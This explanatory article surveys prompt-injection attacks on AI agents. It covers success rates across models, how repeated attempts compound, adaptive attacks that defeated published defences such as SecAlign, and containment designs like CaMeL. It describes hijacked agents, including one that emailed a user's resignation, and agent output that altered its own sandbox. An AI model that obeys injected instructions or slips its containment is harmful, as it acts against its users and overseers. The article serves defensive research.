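OpenAI tests its models with GPT-Red, a language model that it rewards for finding successful attacks. In August 2026 GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05 per cent of GPT-Red's direct attacks and 3.77 per cent of its indirect ones, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reported. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reported that Astra failed on 0.21 per cent of indirect attacks. But Astra had trained against the same kind of automated attacker, so this figure may understate its vulnerability.

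Gray Swan, an outside security company, also measured an improvement. Its test uses 1,810 attacks selected from competitions held up to April 2026 and measures how often at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. The rate was 27.0 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 8.5 per cent for Astra with its safeguards on.

### How repeated attempts add up

An attacker who can send one hostile email can usually send more. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, the probability of at least one success in n attempts is

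$$P_n=1-(1-p)^n$$

If attempts are independent, an attack with a 1 per cent success rate has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). At GPT-5.6 Sol's 3.77 per cent success rate for indirect injection, the chance is 98 per cent, and at Astra's 0.21 per cent it is 19 per cent. Astra's rate per attempt is about an eighteenth of Sol's, but its risk over 100 attempts is about a fifth of Sol's.

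Real attempts are not independent of each other. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* and VentureBeat give figures for different numbers of attempts, shown here with Gray Swan's later results.

| Model | Test | Attempts | At least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Gray Swan, strong attacks | 1 | 4.7% |
| | | 10 | 33.6% |
| | | 100 | 63% |
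| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Coding | 200 | 0% |
| | Graphical interface, no safeguards | 1 | 17.8% |
| | | 200 | 78.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, by June 2026 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 5.5% |
| Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.6% |
| Claude Opus 5, by August 2026 | Gray Swan, general test | 15 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 27.0% |
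| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Gray Swan, 1,810 attacks | 15 | 8.5% |

If attempts were independent, Opus 4.5's attack success rate of 4.7 per cent would have risen to 38 per cent after ten attempts and 99 per cent after 100. The measured figures are lower, probably because some targets are much easier to attack than others. Suppose attacks never succeed against half of all targets and succeed 2 per cent of the time against the other half. The average success rate is 1 per cent, but after 100 attempts on each target, an attacker has succeeded against only 43 per cent of them. An attacker who finds a weak target succeeds much more often than average.

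Opus 4.6's vulnerability depended heavily on the setting. The model resisted every attack while coding, but when it worked through a graphical interface, an attacker with 200 attempts succeeded 78.6 per cent of the time. Safeguards reduced that rate only to 57.1 per cent.

Failure rates have already fallen on these tests, contrary to the forecast, though not with every new model. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did no better than Sonnet 4 in Anthropic's browser test. But on Gray Swan's tests, the rate fell by about two-thirds both from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 and from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra. In September 2026, Anthropic reported a further improvement on an outside benchmark for Claude Mythos 5.1.

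However, most of the attacks in Gray Swan's benchmark are older than the newest models, so they weren't designed against them. New attacks can succeed far more often. According to *Defending Your Agents Against Adversarial Trajectory Guidance (And Other Gnarly Things)* (fatherlinux, 2026), in August 2026 two researchers, one of them Rehberger, reported success rates of 60 to 80 per cent against Claude Code running Opus 5. Part of that success came from hostile code rather than instructions to the model, but a user would suffer the same harm.

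Google's newest models seem to follow the same pattern. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* describes its benchmark as the only known one whose attacks succeed against Gemini 4 Carbon. PromptArmor sells security services, so it has an interest in the claim. If the claim is right, the attacks in other benchmarks had stopped working even though the model was still vulnerable.

### Published defences under adaptive attack

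Attack success rates against academic defences have repeatedly risen from near zero to very high as soon as someone designed an attack for the specific defence. StruQ and SecAlign are typical examples. Both separate instructions from data with reserved tokens, and filter those tokens out of incoming text so that an attacker can't forge them. StruQ fine-tunes a model on examples in which it should ignore instructions in the data, while SecAlign trains a model to prefer answers that follow the trusted instruction over those that follow the injected one.

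Attacks written by hand almost never worked against the two defences, StruQ and SecAlign. A standard automated search, which adjusts an attack token by token to make the attacker's desired output more likely, succeeded against StruQ about 60 per cent of the time but hardly ever against SecAlign.

Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025) found in *May I have your Attention?* that this search, which uses gradients to choose which tokens to try, did hardly better on average with that guidance than without it. SecAlign's excellent score therefore owed more to the weakness of the attack than to the strength of the defence. A new search guided by the model's attention succeeded 75 per cent of the time against a SecAlign version of Mistral and 57 per cent against one of Llama 3. With longer attacks, success rates reached 80 per cent.

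Those attackers had the model's weights and knew the entire context, which Pandya and colleagues concede is often unrealistic. A stranger who emails a commercial assistant has neither the weights nor that knowledge. But SecAlign's designers tested it under the same assumption, so the comparison with their near-zero result is fair.

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues did the same on a larger scale in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), which tested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. The defences included prompts that restate the user's request, fine-tuned models and filters that look for attacks. The researchers used gradient-based search, reinforcement learning, random search and human attackers, and tuned each method to the defence. Their attacks succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time against most of the defences, although most had near-zero attack success rates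 in their original evaluations. More than 500 people also competed for $20,000 in prizes, and together they defeated every defence they faced.

The title describes the method. A defender has to publish or deploy a defence first, and the attacker can then study it for as long as it takes. A test that uses only older attacks leaves out this second step. The experiments are strong evidence against the original claims made for the defences, but the team mostly tested each defence on its own, so the results don't give a failure rate for a product that combines several.

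Some newer defences have held up better against attackers who adapt to them. Shilov's gates, for instance, stopped most adaptive attacks in tests where SecAlign stopped few. But SecAlign also looked secure until someone found a better way to search for attacks, and the gates have been public for much less time.

### Training on more attacks

If new attacks keep appearing, a developer can try to find them first. In December 2025 OpenAI described an automated attacker trained by reinforcement learning against the browser agent in ChatGPT Atlas. The attacker proposes an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the agent and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the injection, and repeats the process several times before producing a final version.

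In one attack, OpenAI's own attacker placed a hostile email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked for an out-of-office reply, the agent instead sent the user's resignation to the chief executive. OpenAI trained a new version of the agent against the attacks that worked and released it to all users. OpenAI's attacker has an advantage over outside attackers because OpenAI can see reasoning that it hides from outsiders.

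This kind of training depends on finding varied attacks. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports a November 2026 experiment in which the larger collection of attacks produced the weaker defence. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology ran two automated attack tools against Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on 560 practice tasks. They retrained a separate copy of the model on each tool's successful attacks and tested both copies with three attacks that neither had been trained on.

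| Attack tool | Tasks broken in practice | Successful attacks collected | Worst result after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| PISmith | 68.75% | 7,132 | 47.5% |
| RL-Hammer | 33.39% | 4,282 | 27.5% |

The final column covers only 40 tasks, chosen because simple attacks had already worked on them, so the difference is between 19 hijacked tasks and 11. Chance could explain much of this difference, although the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups. The two collections also came from different tools, so they differed in more than size. The experiment does not show that adding attacks to a collection makes a model weaker, or that either copy was worse than the original model.

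The researchers suspect that repetition limits what agents learn from retraining. Once an attack tool finds a trick that works, it tends to reuse the trick in new words, and its checks for variety measure only the wording. An agent retrained on thousands of versions of a few tricks may learn little about other tricks. This would also explain how a model can resist nearly all the attacks from its developer's tool and still be vulnerable to an outsider's.

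The team's system, PIPETTE, sorts attacks by technique and rewards the attack tool for finding a new technique. It then trains the agent to check before each action whether the action serves the user's request. Standard attacks from AgentDojo, a public benchmark of everyday agent tasks, succeeded less than 0.5 per cent of the time on average against the two small models trained this way. Attackers who rewrote their injections about 250 times still succeeded on up to 10 per cent of the 40 weak tasks. The training did not make the Qwen model worse at ordinary tasks, of which it completed 64.95 per cent, compared with 61.86 per cent before.

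### Limiting what a hijacked model can do

A failure rate that never reaches zero does not have to mean harm. For an agent that can be hijacked, the risk from one attack is

$$P(\text{harm})=P(\text{hijack})\times P(\text{harm}\mid\text{hijack})$$

Training and filters reduce the first factor. Ordinary software around the model can reduce the second, and if the second falls to zero, the first no longer matters.

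*Cypress Failures Are Untrusted Input to the AI Agent Triaging Them* (Mikhalev, 2026) describes an agent that sorts failed software tests. A customer's note entered the agent's prompt through an error message, and one of three open models acted on the note in 156 of 165 runs, a hijack rate of 95 per cent. The limits Mikhalev had placed around the agent still held. This was one person's test of one system, but it shows that a model's own resistance may matter little if the system around it is well designed.

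CaMeL is a more general design of this kind. Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich introduced it in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), which David C describes as one of the first major publications on the approach. Suppose a customer asks the email assistant to send Alice the file she requested in her last message. CaMeL handles this as follows.

1. A privileged model reads the customer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that finds Alice's message, extracts the name of the file, fetches the file and sends it to her.
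2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program line by line.
3. When a line requires reading a message, the interpreter gives the text to a quarantined model. This model has no tools and can only return a value, such as a file name.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its source and with the people who may see it. Anything calculated from that value inherits the label.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against the developer's policies. If the call breaks a policy, the interpreter blocks it or asks the customer.

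Text in an email can't add a line to the program, because the privileged model writes the program without reading the email. When the customer asks only for a summary, the program contains no line that sends anything, so the stranger's command can't forward the sales figures.

A fixed program isn't enough by itself. If an attacker has taken over Alice's account, her message might trick the quarantined model into returning the name of the sales file. The program would then try to send that file to her address. The labels prevent this because they record that Alice isn't allowed to see the sales figures.

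The guarantee holds even if an attacker completely controls the quarantined model, so better attacks on models cannot break it. It depends on the customer's request being genuine, the interpreter having no bugs and the policies being right. Even then, a hostile email can make the summary false, information can leak through side effects of the program's steps, and labelling a false claim that the department head approved a refund does not make it true. Customers who have to confirm too many calls may also start approving them without looking.

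On AgentDojo, CaMeL solved 77 per cent of tasks with its guarantee in force, compared with 84 per cent for an agent without it, and used nearly three times as many tokens. The loss is concentrated in tasks where the plan depends on content the privileged model cannot see. If a customer says "do whatever the email from my accountant asks", the model has to plan without knowing what the email asks. A coding agent that follows a package's documentation has the same difficulty.

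Simpler designs take less effort but give up more flexibility. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) describes several, such as an agent that only chooses from a fixed list of actions and never reads their results. David C recommends a rule from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista, under which a model that reads someone's text keeps only that person's privileges. An assistant reading a stranger's email would lose access to the customer's files, because the stranger has no access to them.

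Another guide is Willison's "lethal trifecta" of access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside, which together make an agent dangerous. Meta's "rule of two" allows an agent no more than two of these unless a person approves its actions. Poireault quotes Fogel's warning that attacks have worked with only two present. This makes sense, since an agent that can't send data out might still delete it.

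Fogel also lists ways containment has failed. In some attacks, a list of approved commands made the attacker's work easier because it already included every command the attack needed. In others, the agent's output changed the limits of its own sandbox. Developers can correct these design errors, but until they do, the same attack may work every time, unlike one that relies on a model's occasional mistakes. CaMeL avoids the first error by checking where each value came from as well as which tool the program calls.

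Monitoring helps with the remaining risk. An attacker who needs 100 attempts leaves traces of the failed ones, and David C advises developers to log failed tool calls as an early sign of an attack. Fogel adds that monitoring must run as fast as the agents and be able to stop them automatically.

### Adversarial images and buffer overflows

Adversarial images are a discouraging precedent. In 2013 Szegedy and colleagues found that changes too small for people to notice could make a neural network misclassify a picture, and many proposed defences followed. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner examined nine of them in 2018 and broke six completely and one partly. *The Attacker Moves Second*, which Carlini later co-wrote, found much the same pattern.

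Progress has been slow. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, ordinary classifiers are almost perfect when no one is attacking them. Bartoldson and colleagues reported in 2024 that their best model got 74 per cent right under attack, and estimated that people would get about 90 per cent. That result came more than ten years after the problem became known, on a task much simpler than reading email.

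Text attackers have more freedom than image attackers in one respect. Pandya and colleagues point out that research on images limits how far an attacker may change a picture, while an email or web page has no such natural limit. An attack can be as long as the model's context window allows.

The precedent of image classifiers fits language models well, because both are trained networks that nobody can check on every input, but it fits agents less well. A classifier's answer is its whole output, so other software has little to check it against. An agent does harm through actions, and a program can check an email's recipient even if the model has badly misread the email's contents.

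Buffer overflows are the more encouraging precedent. They occur when a program copies input into a block of memory without checking that it fits. The excess overwrites nearby memory, which may include the address of the next instruction, and an attacker can use this to make the processor run data as code. The Morris worm spread partly this way in 1988.

Nobody found a single fix for buffer overflows. From 1998, compilers could add a check value that an overflow would alter. In the following decade, operating systems began marking areas of memory as data that the processor must not run, and loading programs at unpredictable addresses. Attackers responded by reusing fragments of a program's own code instead of injecting their own. Newer programming languages prevent most overflows. Google reported that memory-safety errors, the category that includes overflows, fell from 76 per cent of Android's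 vulnerabilities in 2019 to 24 per cent in 2024. Overflows still occur, but attackers now usually have to combine one with other flaws to exploit it.

David C objects to both this comparison and the one with SQL injection because processors and databases already treat instructions and data differently. This is a good reason to doubt that a boundary inside current models will ever be as firm as one in memory. But the software around an agent does distinguish text from tool calls, and CaMeL puts its boundary there. Attackers' response to protected memory suggests that such designs could still be exploited, because an attacker who can no longer inject a command may still misuse the steps the customer asked for.

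The history of SQL injection suggests that containment could take a long time even with a known remedy. Attackers were using SQL injection in the 1990s, and parameterised queries prevent it completely. Yet David C places its peak around 2010, after developers had built databases into websites without protecting them. Developers are now adding language models to applications in much the same way, and the available protection against prompt injection is more burdensome and less complete than parameterised queries.
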